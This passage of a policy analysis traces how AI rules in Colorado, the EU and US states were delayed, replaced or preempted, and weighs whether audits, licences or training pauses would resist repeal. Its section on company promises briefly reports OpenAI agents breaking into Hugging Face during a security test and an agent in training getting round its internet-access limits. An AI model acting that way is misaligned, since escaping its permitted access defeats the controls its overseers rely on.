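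Governor Jared Polis signed the bill on 17 May 2024 despite speculation that he might veto it. His reason, quoted in The Colorado Sun (2024), was that the distant start date left "ample time for any improvements". Legislators failed to agree on changes in the 2025 regular session. Polis then put the law on the agenda of an August special session, which he had called mainly to close a $750 million state budget gap.

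Colorado's AI law then drew four rival bills and more than 150 lobbyists, according to Business Law Today's *Colorado’s AI Act*. Companies complained about the cost of complying, and the state's budget director estimated that the law would cost the state $2.5 million to $5 million a year, Taft's *Colorado Gives Businesses Breathing Room Before AI Act Takes Effect* reports. The technology industry and consumer advocates seemed to have a deal one Sunday evening, but it had collapsed by Monday morning. Legislators could agree only to delay the law's start to 30 June 2026. The Colorado Sun (2025) reported that the law's author, Robert Rodriguez, proposed the delay after giving up on a compromise, and that his co-sponsor, Brianna Titone, voted against it because she thought the companies had refused to negotiate.

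In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to stop the law, and the Justice Department asked to join the case on xAI's side. On 1 May Rodriguez introduced a replacement, which passed the Senate by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6 on 9 May (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). Polis signed it on 14 May, 47 days before the 2024 act was due to begin, so that act never took effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

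| | 2024 act | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care to prevent discrimination | Yes | No |
| Risk-management programme and impact assessments | Yes | No |
| Reporting discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | No |
| Notice to people when AI influences a decision about them | Yes | Yes |
| Chance to correct data and ask for a human review | Yes | Yes, with review only as far as is "commercially reasonable" |
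| Start date | February 2026, then June 2026 | January 2027 |

Some companies had already adapted to Colorado's 2024 act, which gave a defence to any company that followed a recognised risk framework and found and corrected its own violations. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) reports that this defence affected many compliance budgets. The law firm advises clients to keep the testing programmes they built because they are still good practice, although the new law gives no reward for them.

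The replacement is stricter in a few places. It voids contract terms that protect a company against the cost of its own discriminatory use of these tools. Companies generally have 60 days to correct a violation before the attorney general can sue, but that right expires in 2030, an unusual sunset clause because it makes the law stricter.

Business groups have since asked for more time again. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for duties to begin at least twelve months after Colorado published its final rules. The state adopted rules on 19 November and kept the January date, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). However, a court order agreed between xAI and the attorney general stops him from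 acting on any violation that occurs before the court rules on xAI's request to block the law, or in the two weeks after that ruling. xAI need not make the request until 28 days after the rules become final, so he may never be able to act on violations in the law's first weeks.

### Europe postpones one set of duties and keeps another

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024, with duties starting in stages. The heaviest duties fall on high-risk systems. They were to apply from August 2026 to systems such as those employers use for hiring, and from August 2027 to systems such as those that control the safety of machines.

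In July 2025 more than forty European companies, including the aircraft maker Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The European Commission publicly refused, then proposed a delay itself that November. The official bodies writing the technical standards had fallen behind, so companies could not easily show that they complied. The amending law, known as the Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties were due. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the new dates for the high-risk duties are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The Omnibus also added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.

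The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties rather than repealing them, so anyone who had begun preparing will still need most of that work if the new dates hold. A second postponement would be easier to justify than repeal, though, because the first set a precedent.

The act's duties on general-purpose models went ahead in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers for breaking them since August 2026. All developers of such models must document them and publish a summary of the training data. Models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations count as a possible risk to society at large unless the developer shows otherwise, and their developers must also test them, reduce the dangers and report serious incidents.

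Developers had done more to adapt to these duties than to the high-risk ones. In 2025 many of the largest signed a code of practice that explains how to comply, although Meta refused. There are also few developers, and most had already been testing their models for dangerous abilities. The high-risk duties apply to thousands of banks, employers and manufacturers, many of which had never done anything similar.

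### American state laws on frontier developers

The American laws closest to a frontier-AI regime are state laws. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, has been in force since January 2026. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state, and they may not punish employees who raise concerns. Newsom had vetoed a much stronger bill a year earlier. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already publishing safety frameworks, so they had little to change.

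New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul narrowed it before signing, partly to bring it closer to California's law. State laws on limited liability companies also became more alike as they spread. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires certain large developers to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and, from 2028, pay for an independent audit every year, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s Revamped AI Law Charts a New Course* (2026). In California, two bills were introduced in 2025. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state, and SB 813 as first written would have let approved private bodies certify models, giving developers some protection in court. Audit requirements give auditors an interest in keeping them, just as accountants have an interest in keeping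 a complicated tax code, but Illinois has not yet required its first audit.

None of these laws had lost any of its requirements by December 2026, but most had hardly had time to. The main threat to them came from the federal government.

### Federal attempts to override the states

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from the budget bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) lists that vote among several defeats for the technology industry. The industry's cost argument relies on an estimate by its trade association, CCIA, that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. That figure depends on CCIA's assumptions about how fast firms would adopt AI.

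The administration then acted without Congress. Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, proposed a policy statement that federal rules override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of these measures is a statute, and the privacy group EPIC argues that a president has no power to cancel state laws.

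No court had ruled on the question by the end of November, but the pressure may have had an effect in Colorado, where the Justice Department intervened in the lawsuit three weeks before Polis signed the replacement law. The legislature had been trying to change the law for nearly two years, so the lawsuit can at most have sped up the change. Under Foster's model, Order 14365 would also be vulnerable to the next president, who would find a task force victory in court much harder to undo.

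Congress came closer to a statute in 2026. In June Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that would override certain state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, said on a panel (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). The resulting FRONTIER Act covers developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. It would stop states from adding duties on these developers in risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the subjects of the laws in California, Illinois and New York.

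Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections. That month Trahan proposed making the bill a floor, which would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in place. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, Lau and colleagues report. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that on 22 November the National Governors Association asked Congress to let states keep protecting consumers, workers and children while the federal government handled national and international risks. A federal floor would protect a state's frontier law from the task force, but it would not stop that state's own legislature from weakening it.

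### Promises by companies

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, promised in September 2023 to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It dropped that pledge in a new version of its policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Nobody outside the company could veto the change or sue over it.

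OpenAI, by contrast, stopped work that no law required it to stop. In July 2026, during a security test, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. On 18 August the company said it had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) records that it also held back its largest planned run until 28 August. A second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got round limits on its internet access. OpenAI stopped that run and suspended other training and testing of its most capable models. It set no date for resuming, only the condition that it was confident in additional safeguards. OpenAI, which was bearing the cost of the delay, would itself judge whether that condition was met.

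On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mondaq's *Colorado’s Proposed ADMT Rules* (2026) lists its provisions as internal controls, safety teams, independent outside evaluation and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, so a signatory can abandon it without breaking the law.

### How quickly each form gave way

| Rule | Legal form | Adopted | Reversed or weakened | Time between | Had the main duties begun? |
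|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14110 | Executive order | October 2023 | January 2025 | 15 months | Yes, in part |
| Diffusion rule | Agency regulation | January 2025 | May 2025 | 4 months | No |
| Colorado's AI Act | State statute | May 2024 | Delayed August 2025, replaced May 2026 | 15 and 24 months | No |
| High-risk duties in the AI Act | EU regulation | August 2024 | Postponed July 2026 | 24 months | No |
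| Anthropic's pledge to pause | Company promise | September 2023 | February 2026 | 29 months | Yes |

How long each rule lasted after adoption is a poor way to compare the forms. Anthropic's pledge lasted longest, although it had the least legal force, but the company kept it for as long as it wanted to. Biden's order lasted fifteen months because the next inauguration was fifteen months away.

A more useful measure is how long each reversal took once someone who wanted it could begin it. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI within hours of taking office, and his officials dropped the diffusion rule in under four months. The EU took eight months to get from the Commission's proposal to a postponement, because the European Parliament and the member states also had to agree. Colorado replaced its law two years after the governor reluctantly signed it. By this measure, the types of rule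 rank as their veto points would suggest, with the promise and the executive order easiest to undo. But Colorado's final bill passed both chambers in eight days, so most of the delay came from the failure to agree on a bill rather than from the procedure.

Three of the five rules were undone or delayed two, six and 47 days before their main duties would have begun. Polis had accepted Colorado's law because its late start left time to change it. Long lead times let people prepare, but they also give opponents a deadline to organise around before the rule has any results for supporters to defend. This timing fits the prediction that repeal comes early, before people have adapted. But each of these rules also burdened organised companies, so public choice offers another explanation.

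The record covers about three years, which is too short to estimate how durable the surviving rules are. SB 53 has been in force for eleven months. Even if California had a 50 per cent chance of repealing it each year, the law would have lasted this long about 53 per cent of the time. A rule with a 5 per cent yearly chance of repeal survives three years 86 per cent of the time, and one with a 20 per cent chance survives 51 per cent of the time. To tell those two rates apart, researchers would need many more rules or decades of data, whereas Freitas-Groff had hundreds of policies over a century.

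The same change of president ended both the order and the diffusion rule and brought the federal lawsuit against Colorado, so these are not three independent tests of how different legal forms hold up. Most of the rules that fell were also unlike the ones that stand. Colorado's act and the EU's high-risk duties reached thousands of ordinary businesses, whereas SB 53 and similar laws bind a few large developers that already did much of what the laws require. These laws may have survived because they require so little. No state has yet enforced a costly frontier duty long enough for anyone to campaign against it, and no governor has yet inherited such a law from a predecessor. That will change for SB 53 in January 2027, when Newsom leaves office.

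## Which mechanism would dominate in a frontier-AI regime?

Frontier-AI rules are new, so any forecast of what would protect them from repeal is an inference from what each group stands to gain or lose, though there is now some evidence on lobbying and compliance costs.

### Who has a stake

The developers that face the heaviest duties are few and rich. In Illinois, these duties apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and earn more than $500 million a year. A handful of companies qualify, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. Olson would expect such a small group to organise easily, but its members have not acted together. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, while TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected to its audits, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial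 intelligence accountability bill*.

Smaller developers mostly escape the heaviest duties because they earn too little. Open-weight developers, large and small, release their models' parameters for anyone to download. They can't withdraw a model afterwards or see how others alter it, so a law that held them responsible for later uses would cost them far more than it would cost a company that runs its models on its own servers.

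Auditors and evaluators sell tests and inspections. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes a system of independent audits, lists the likely providers as specialist companies and non-profits, law firms, accounting firms, computer-security testers and government bodies.

Among public agencies, the one with the largest stake in keeping its AI law is likely to be in New York. The state's law gives rule-making power to a new office in its financial regulator, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois sends developers' reports to its emergency management agency and attorney general, which have plenty of other work. Niskanen's theory suggests that New York's office would defend its law harder, because the office would have little to do without it.

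Firms that build products on frontier models have no duties under these laws, but National Law Review expects the laws to change their contracts with developers, supplier checks and incident plans.

Lastly, two thirds of voters in a November 2026 exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Those voters are as scattered as Olson's households, and their interest may fade, as it did after most of the referendums that Freitas-Groff studied.

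### Money on both sides

Two campaign groups spent heavily on AI policy in the 2026 congressional elections.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation under a single national law | Stricter oversight |
| Best-known donors | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Anthropic and its co-founder Dario Amodei |
| Spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
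| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races undecided at the time of the count | 10 of 17 |

In Wilson's terms, frontier rules put costs on a few firms to benefit many people. One of those firms paid for much of the campaign for regulation, although one would expect the industry to unite against it. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Public First's fundraising arm had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reports that Meta announced $65 million for groups working on state elections.

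The results are weak evidence of what money can buy, because many of Leading the Future's winners had safe seats and the group planned advertisements about the economy and immigration that might not mention AI. The two groups opposed each other directly when Alex Bores, the author of New York's frontier law, ran for Congress. Public First spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, and he lost the primary in June. Brockman then dropped a second donation of $25 million because so many OpenAI employees objected. A theory that treats each developer as a single profit-seeker leaves out this kind of disagreement within a company.

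The election did give the state laws some new defenders. Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who both helped write their states' AI laws, won seats in the House, which could vote to override those laws. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out that no AI regulation can pass the Senate without 60 votes. Democrats will have 56 seats, according to Lau and colleagues, so they will need at least four Republican votes and the president's signature. The same obstacles would make any federal rule that passed hard to repeal.

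### Three questions about repeal

Three questions help identify what would protect each form of regime from repeal. Whose asset would lose its value if the government repealed the rule? Whose costs would rise? Who has made plans that assume the rule will last? The first question concerns rents and the other two concern adaptation. The answers below are inferences.

| | Whose asset dies with repeal? | Whose future costs rise? | Who plans on its lasting? |
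|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties | Almost nobody's | Officials and researchers who use the reports | Customers whose contracts refer to them |
| Mandatory audits | Auditors who hold accreditations and contracts | Insurers, investors and customers, who would have to check developers themselves | Audit firms that hire and train staff |
| Licences | Licensed developers, and investors who paid extra for their shares | Customers and courts that treat a licence as proof of care | Officials who review applications; firms that build on licensed models |
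| Pause on training | Leading developers, if the pause stops rivals from overtaking them | Governments that fear a sudden jump in abilities when training resumes | Developers that let research staff go; workers whose jobs AI threatens |

Whether a developer benefits from a rule depends on how much the rule costs it and how much profit the rule protects from new competitors. Suppose, for illustration, that a rule costs a developer $50 million a year. If it keeps out competitors who would have taken $200 million a year of the developer's profits, the developer is $150 million a year better off and should defend the rule. If it keeps nobody out, repeal would save the developer $50 million a year. That saving might fall to $20 million or even $5 million as staff learn, but the developer would still be better off without the rule.

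| Profit the rule protects each year | Developer's net gain from the rule when it costs $50 million | Net gain once learning cuts the cost to $20 million |
|---|---|---|
| $200 million | +$150 million | +$180 million |
| $30 million | −$20 million | +$10 million |
| Nothing | −$50 million | −$20 million |

In this example, learning makes the developer change sides only if the profit protected from competition lies between the old and new costs of complying. Otherwise, the size of that profit determines which side the developer takes.

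The existing laws probably give large developers almost no shield, at least against small rivals. Peltzman argued that large drug companies can afford rules that small ones can't. But in Illinois, firms with revenue below $500 million escape the heaviest duties, and the proposed federal FRONTIER Act would also vary its duties with a developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. A large competitor's compliance costs don't put a start-up at a disadvantage if the start-up pays nothing to comply.

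On these figures, OpenAI and Anthropic should have opposed the Illinois bill. They may have supported it because they already did much of what it requires. If a developer would spend $45 million a year on testing and security anyway, the rule costs it only $5 million more, and it may gain if a rich rival that had skipped this work now has to spend the full $50 million. The realistic alternative may also have been a different law, perhaps a stricter one. Or Anthropic's leaders may simply believe in regulation, as Wilson thought many campaigners do. All three explanations fit their support for a mild law, so that support is poor evidence of rent-seeking.

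### Reporting duties

Official and unofficial estimates suggest that reporting takes a large developer very little work. The Commerce Department expected the reporting rule under Biden's order to take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) reports that the US Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and CCIA called this far too low. Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, asked three language models to estimate the work as a company's compliance officer would, and their figures for the first year ran from 280 to 1,140 hours.

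Rinehart's *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025) applied a similar method to the much stronger June 2025 version of the RAISE Act. The models estimated 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 in each later year. At $100 an hour, the highest figure is $281,000, or less than 0.06 per cent of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue. These are software-generated guesses about a bill that New York later narrowed, and they count staff time but not the cost of delaying a release or admitting to a problem. The fall after the first year looks like a learning effect, but nobody has measured it.

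A reporting duty involves such small stakes that neither rents nor learning gives anyone much reason to defend it. Its low cost also gives developers little reason to attack it. It could then stay in force for a long time because attention fades.

Coordination between states adds some protection against repeal. The laws in California, New York and Illinois are similar, and lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40 per cent of the American AI market, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). Suppose a developer spends 2,000 hours a year on a safety framework that satisfies all three states and another 200 hours on each state's own forms. If one state repealed its law, the developer would save 200 hours. If Congress overrode all three laws, it would save 2,600. A developer that wanted to escape these duties would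 therefore have little reason to lobby individual states and much more reason to lobby Congress.

For reporting duties, adaptation looks slightly stronger than rents, but neglect looks stronger than either. A duty written into a statute would probably end when Congress replaced it with a national one, perhaps weaker. A duty that rests on a president's order could end on the next inauguration day, as Biden's did. These are the safest of the forecasts, because reporting duties already exist and even critics' estimates of their costs look small.

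### Audits

An audit requirement creates a line of business that depends on it. The Illinois bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, defended the requirement partly by pointing to small specialist firms and large accounting firms that could do the work. Lawmakers clarified who would qualify as an auditor and delayed the requirement's start from 2027 to 2028. Firms that hope for this work will have had more than a year to prepare before Illinois requires its first audit.

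The auditors' interest has begun to show in Washington too. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which promotes independent audits, called the FRONTIER Act the strongest federal proposal so far, in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. It may have said so because it believes in audits, but it would also probably grow if Congress required them. The bill provides for licensed verifiers, according to PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act*. If the government licensed only a few, they could charge high fees, and auditors rather than developers would gain the control over entry that Stigler expected industries to seek.

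However, the auditors with the most to lose from repeal would probably be the weakest lobbyists. Suppose five developers each pay $5 million a year for audits. A specialist firm might depend on those fees to survive, but the whole market would be worth only $25 million a year. The largest accounting firms have the lobbyists, but they each earn tens of billions of dollars a year, so this market would hardly matter to them.

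Specialists would also depend heavily on the companies they inspect. Standards in other industries treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence when it supplies more than about 10 or 15 per cent of the firm's fees. A firm that worked only for frontier developers would need at least ten clients paying equal fees to stay within a 10 per cent limit, or seven to stay within 15 per cent, and there may not be that many developers to audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* concedes that the limit may have to be higher, and recommends finding ways to pay auditors that don't make them depend on the companies they audit. Keith reports that legislators in Utah are worried about the same conflict of interest.

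An auditor in this position wants the requirement to survive but has reason not to upset its clients. Developers that can't get rid of the audit may settle for an easy one. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that audits could turn into box-ticking. There is not yet an agreed standard for detecting this. At the panel Keith covered, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, said lawmakers should first define what an audit would measure.

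American financial auditing offers a rough precedent. After the Enron scandal, in 2002, Congress required listed companies to pay for an audit of their internal financial controls. Companies complained about the fees for years. Congress permanently exempted small companies in 2010, and in 2012 it gave many newly listed ones up to five years' relief. Large companies still have to buy the audit. Accounting firms had fees to protect, but investors had also come to rely on the reports, so the case doesn't show which kept the rule in place.

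For frontier AI, rents seem likely to matter first, because auditors will have fees to defend as soon as the audit requirement starts. Adaptation could come to matter more if insurers, investors and customers began to demand audit reports for their own purposes, and developers might then keep buying audits even after repeal. This forecast is less certain than the one for reporting duties, because it depends on how many auditors there are and who pays them. An audit rule that survives its first few years would probably remain law but become less demanding. If it ended altogether, the most likely cause would be a federal law that overrode it.

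### Licences

A licence could be worth a lot to its holder from the start. In the illustrative example, the rule leaves a protected developer $150 million a year better off. With a discount rate of 5 per cent and a 10 per cent yearly chance of repeal, the earlier formula for the price of a taxi licence implies that this gain adds $1 billion to the company's value. Investors who buy shares afterwards pay for that added value, as do employees who take part of their wages in shares. Like Tullock's later licence-holders, they would lose from repeal without having made an unusual profit. Leading the Future's entire reported spending of $54 million is about a third of this one developer's yearly gain.

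The size of the gain would depend on how the government issued licences. If anybody who passed a safety test could get one, only the cost and delay of the test would protect licence holders from competition. If the government limited the number of licences, they would be more like taxi medallions.

Stigler's theory suggests that leading developers would ask for licences. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a Senate committee for an agency that would license the most capable models. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous. His reversal counts against the idea that developers reliably want licences. It may reflect changed competition, since OpenAI's main rivals now include companies rich enough to pass any test that OpenAI could pass.

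Adaptation would be slower, but it could reach further than under the other forms. Developers would learn how to apply, and officials how to judge applications. Courts might treat a licence as evidence that a developer had been careful, and hospitals or banks might refuse to use unlicensed models. If experienced applicants were approved faster than newcomers, adaptation would also create a rent, as in the earlier example of a firm whose learning kept rivals out.

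Rents look like the stronger protection against repeal in the first years, provided that licences keep competitors out. This is a low-confidence judgement, because no American law requires frontier developers to hold a licence, and the result depends on details that nobody has written yet. The most likely opponents of licensing are open-weight developers, start-ups that want to grow and customers who pay higher prices. They might succeed if a large developer supported repeal, as United Airlines supported airline deregulation in 1977. Otherwise, a licensing law might well survive while covering less and less of what worried legislators.

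### When the threshold stops fitting

A law that uses a computing threshold may lose much of its effect before anybody has had time to adapt to it. How soon this happens depends on how fast developers cut the computation needed for a given ability. In computer vision, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every nine months, though with wide uncertainty.

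If the same rate applies to the models that frontier laws cover, the computation they need would halve twice in the 18 months between the governor's signing of the Illinois law and the start of its main duties. A model that needed 4 × 10²⁶ operations when he signed would need only 10²⁶ when the duties began, and could escape them. After five years, the same ability would need about a hundredth of the original computation. In the earlier example of learning, a firm took five years to halve its compliance costs.

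The law would still cover the leading developers, because they keep training larger models, but it would miss a follower that reached last year's abilities with a smaller training run. If followers could sell similar models without paying for audits or licences, the rule would put the firms that had supported it at a disadvantage. Those firms would then have reason to ask for a lower threshold or for repeal.

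National Law Review notes that cheaper computing may also bring more companies above the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Compliance could then burden firms whose models are unremarkable, and the rule could gain more opponents.

Deciding what to count is also difficult. Suppose a developer uses 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model and another 0.3 × 10²⁶ to generate its training data. The model crosses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations only if the second figure counts. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) identified only two published sets of guidelines on such questions, a European Commission draft and one from the Frontier Model Forum, a group of large technology companies. Developers can therefore try to influence which models a threshold covers without asking a legislature to amend it.

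New York now uses revenue instead of computation to decide which developers count as large, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A developer can then still count as large if it learns to train models with less computation, but a new company could train a very capable model before it had sold anything and not count as large. California's technology department may recommend new definitions as the technology changes, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, but a recommendation does not change the law. An agency with the power to change the threshold itself could act faster, though developers would then concentrate their lobbying on that agency.

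Drift is therefore a serious possibility for reporting duties, audits and licences that depend on a fixed number. It would probably come before lock-in through learning, and could come before repeal too, because it doesn't require anyone to win a vote.

### Would a pause harden?

People disagree more sharply about a pause on training. Some think a temporary pause would become permanent, while others think it would collapse within months. Germany's nuclear policy is the usual example of a temporary pause becoming permanent. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the German government suspended operation of its oldest reactors for three months. Parliament then voted to close all of the country's reactors, and the last ones shut in 2023. However, Germany had already passed a law to phase out nuclear power in 2002, and the government had extended the reactors' lives only a few months before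 the accident. The suspension therefore brought back a policy that already had organised support.

The pause's opponents would weaken as researchers took other jobs and suppliers turned to other customers, which is one argument for hardening, but the pause would gain no defenders. Suppose a blocked model would bring in $1 billion a year, but after three years its developer would have to spend $400 million rebuilding its team before it could train the model. Ending the pause would be worth less to the developer than before, but the developer would still want to end it.

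Expectations could matter more. A developer that expects a short pause will keep its team together and prepare the next training run, so it will press to end the pause as soon as possible. If it expects a long one, it may dismiss researchers and use its chips to run existing models. Like the refrigerator makers, developers could help bring about whichever outcome they expect.

Officials would have reason to be cautious, because they would face public anger if they allowed a model that caused a disaster, but few people would notice a useful model that nobody had trained. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* relays a related argument that regulation predictably fails by preventing good things as well as bad ones. Its example is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, under which it says there has been no major accident since 1975 and almost no plants have been built. But a reactor at Three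 Mile Island partly melted down in 1979, and dozens of reactors already under construction opened after 1975. The commission may still have raised the cost of new plants, but falling demand also discouraged utilities from ordering them.

A condition for ending the pause could be impossible to meet. If the law required developers to prove that a new model was safe, officials would need a test that could prove it. A model might behave safely in the test but not outside it, and no agreed method rules this out. The pause would then continue by default, as did some state restrictions on nuclear plants that were tied to the opening of a federal waste site.

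The argument that best fits path dependence in the narrow sense concerns the jump in abilities when training resumes. Chips and training methods would keep improving during a pause, so the longer it lasted, the larger the first new model could be, and the more dangerous it might seem to allow it. Each year would therefore make the pause harder to end. A government could reduce this problem by raising the limit in steps. Suppose the largest run developers can afford starts at the limit and grows fourfold each year. After a two-year pause, it would be 16 times the limit. If the government then doubled the limit every three months, the limit would catch up in two more years.

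Some people would also support a pause for reasons unrelated to safety. Workers who fear for their jobs might want to keep it even if developers could show that their models were harmless. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that a Michigan candidate who had called for a pause on AI development won a House seat in November 2026, and that members of both parties have shown interest in banning superintelligence, AI that would far exceed human abilities. If most voters would choose a pause even if none were in place, its survival would not be lock-in.

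### Would a pause collapse?

The case for collapse starts from Olson's theory. A few rich developers would bear most of the visible cost of a pause, and that cost would grow. If a pause cost them $100 million in lost profit in its first month, and the loss grew by 5 per cent a month, they would be losing about $180 million a month after one year and $580 million a month after three. The public would not see its benefit, because people can't observe a disaster that doesn't happen.

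This assumes that the developers would all lose, but they might not, because part of what each spends on a new model only keeps it level with the others. Some economists think that American cigarette companies gained from the 1971 ban on broadcast advertising because they no longer had to match each other's spending. Suppose three developers each spend $5 billion a year on training new models. If the new models only moved customers from one developer to another, a pause would save each of them $5 billion. If the models also brought each developer $8 billion a year from new customers, a pause would cost each of them $3 billion.

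A pause would also affect companies differently, because it would stop rivals from catching up with the company that has the best model. The leader might therefore defend the pause while the others attacked it. Public-choice theory predicts that the pause would collapse if new models bring in a lot of new business, but that the industry would be divided over it if they mostly take customers from rivals. Investors have put enormous sums into new computing capacity, which suggests that they expect a lot of new business.

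Voluntary pauses, such as OpenAI's in 2026, are a poor guide, because the company that bears the cost also decides when to stop. A pause in biology is more useful. In October 2014 the American government stopped funding certain experiments that could make the viruses behind flu, SARS and MERS more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and had officials review proposed experiments one by one instead. The comparison is loose, because the researchers had much less money at stake than AI developers would. But it shows that a pause can turn into something like a licensing system, rather than simply becoming entrenched or collapsing.

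Rivalry between states could break a pause from outside, as it did in September 1961, when the Soviet Union ended a moratorium by resuming nuclear tests.

A pause looks more likely to end early than to become hard to repeal, because developers could campaign against it from the first day, while most of the processes that would entrench it take years. Confidence in this judgement is low, mainly because it is unclear how strongly the public would support a pause and whether the leading developer would gain from it.

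The legal form of the pause would also matter a great deal. A pause for a fixed period would probably lapse, since its supporters would need 60 votes in the Senate to renew it. A pause that lasted until officials judged new models safe would be much harder to end, because its opponents would need 60 votes to repeal it. Even then, officials would face pressure to allow particular training runs. If they allowed enough of them, the pause would become a licensing system, and the developers that had won permission would have a reason to defend it.
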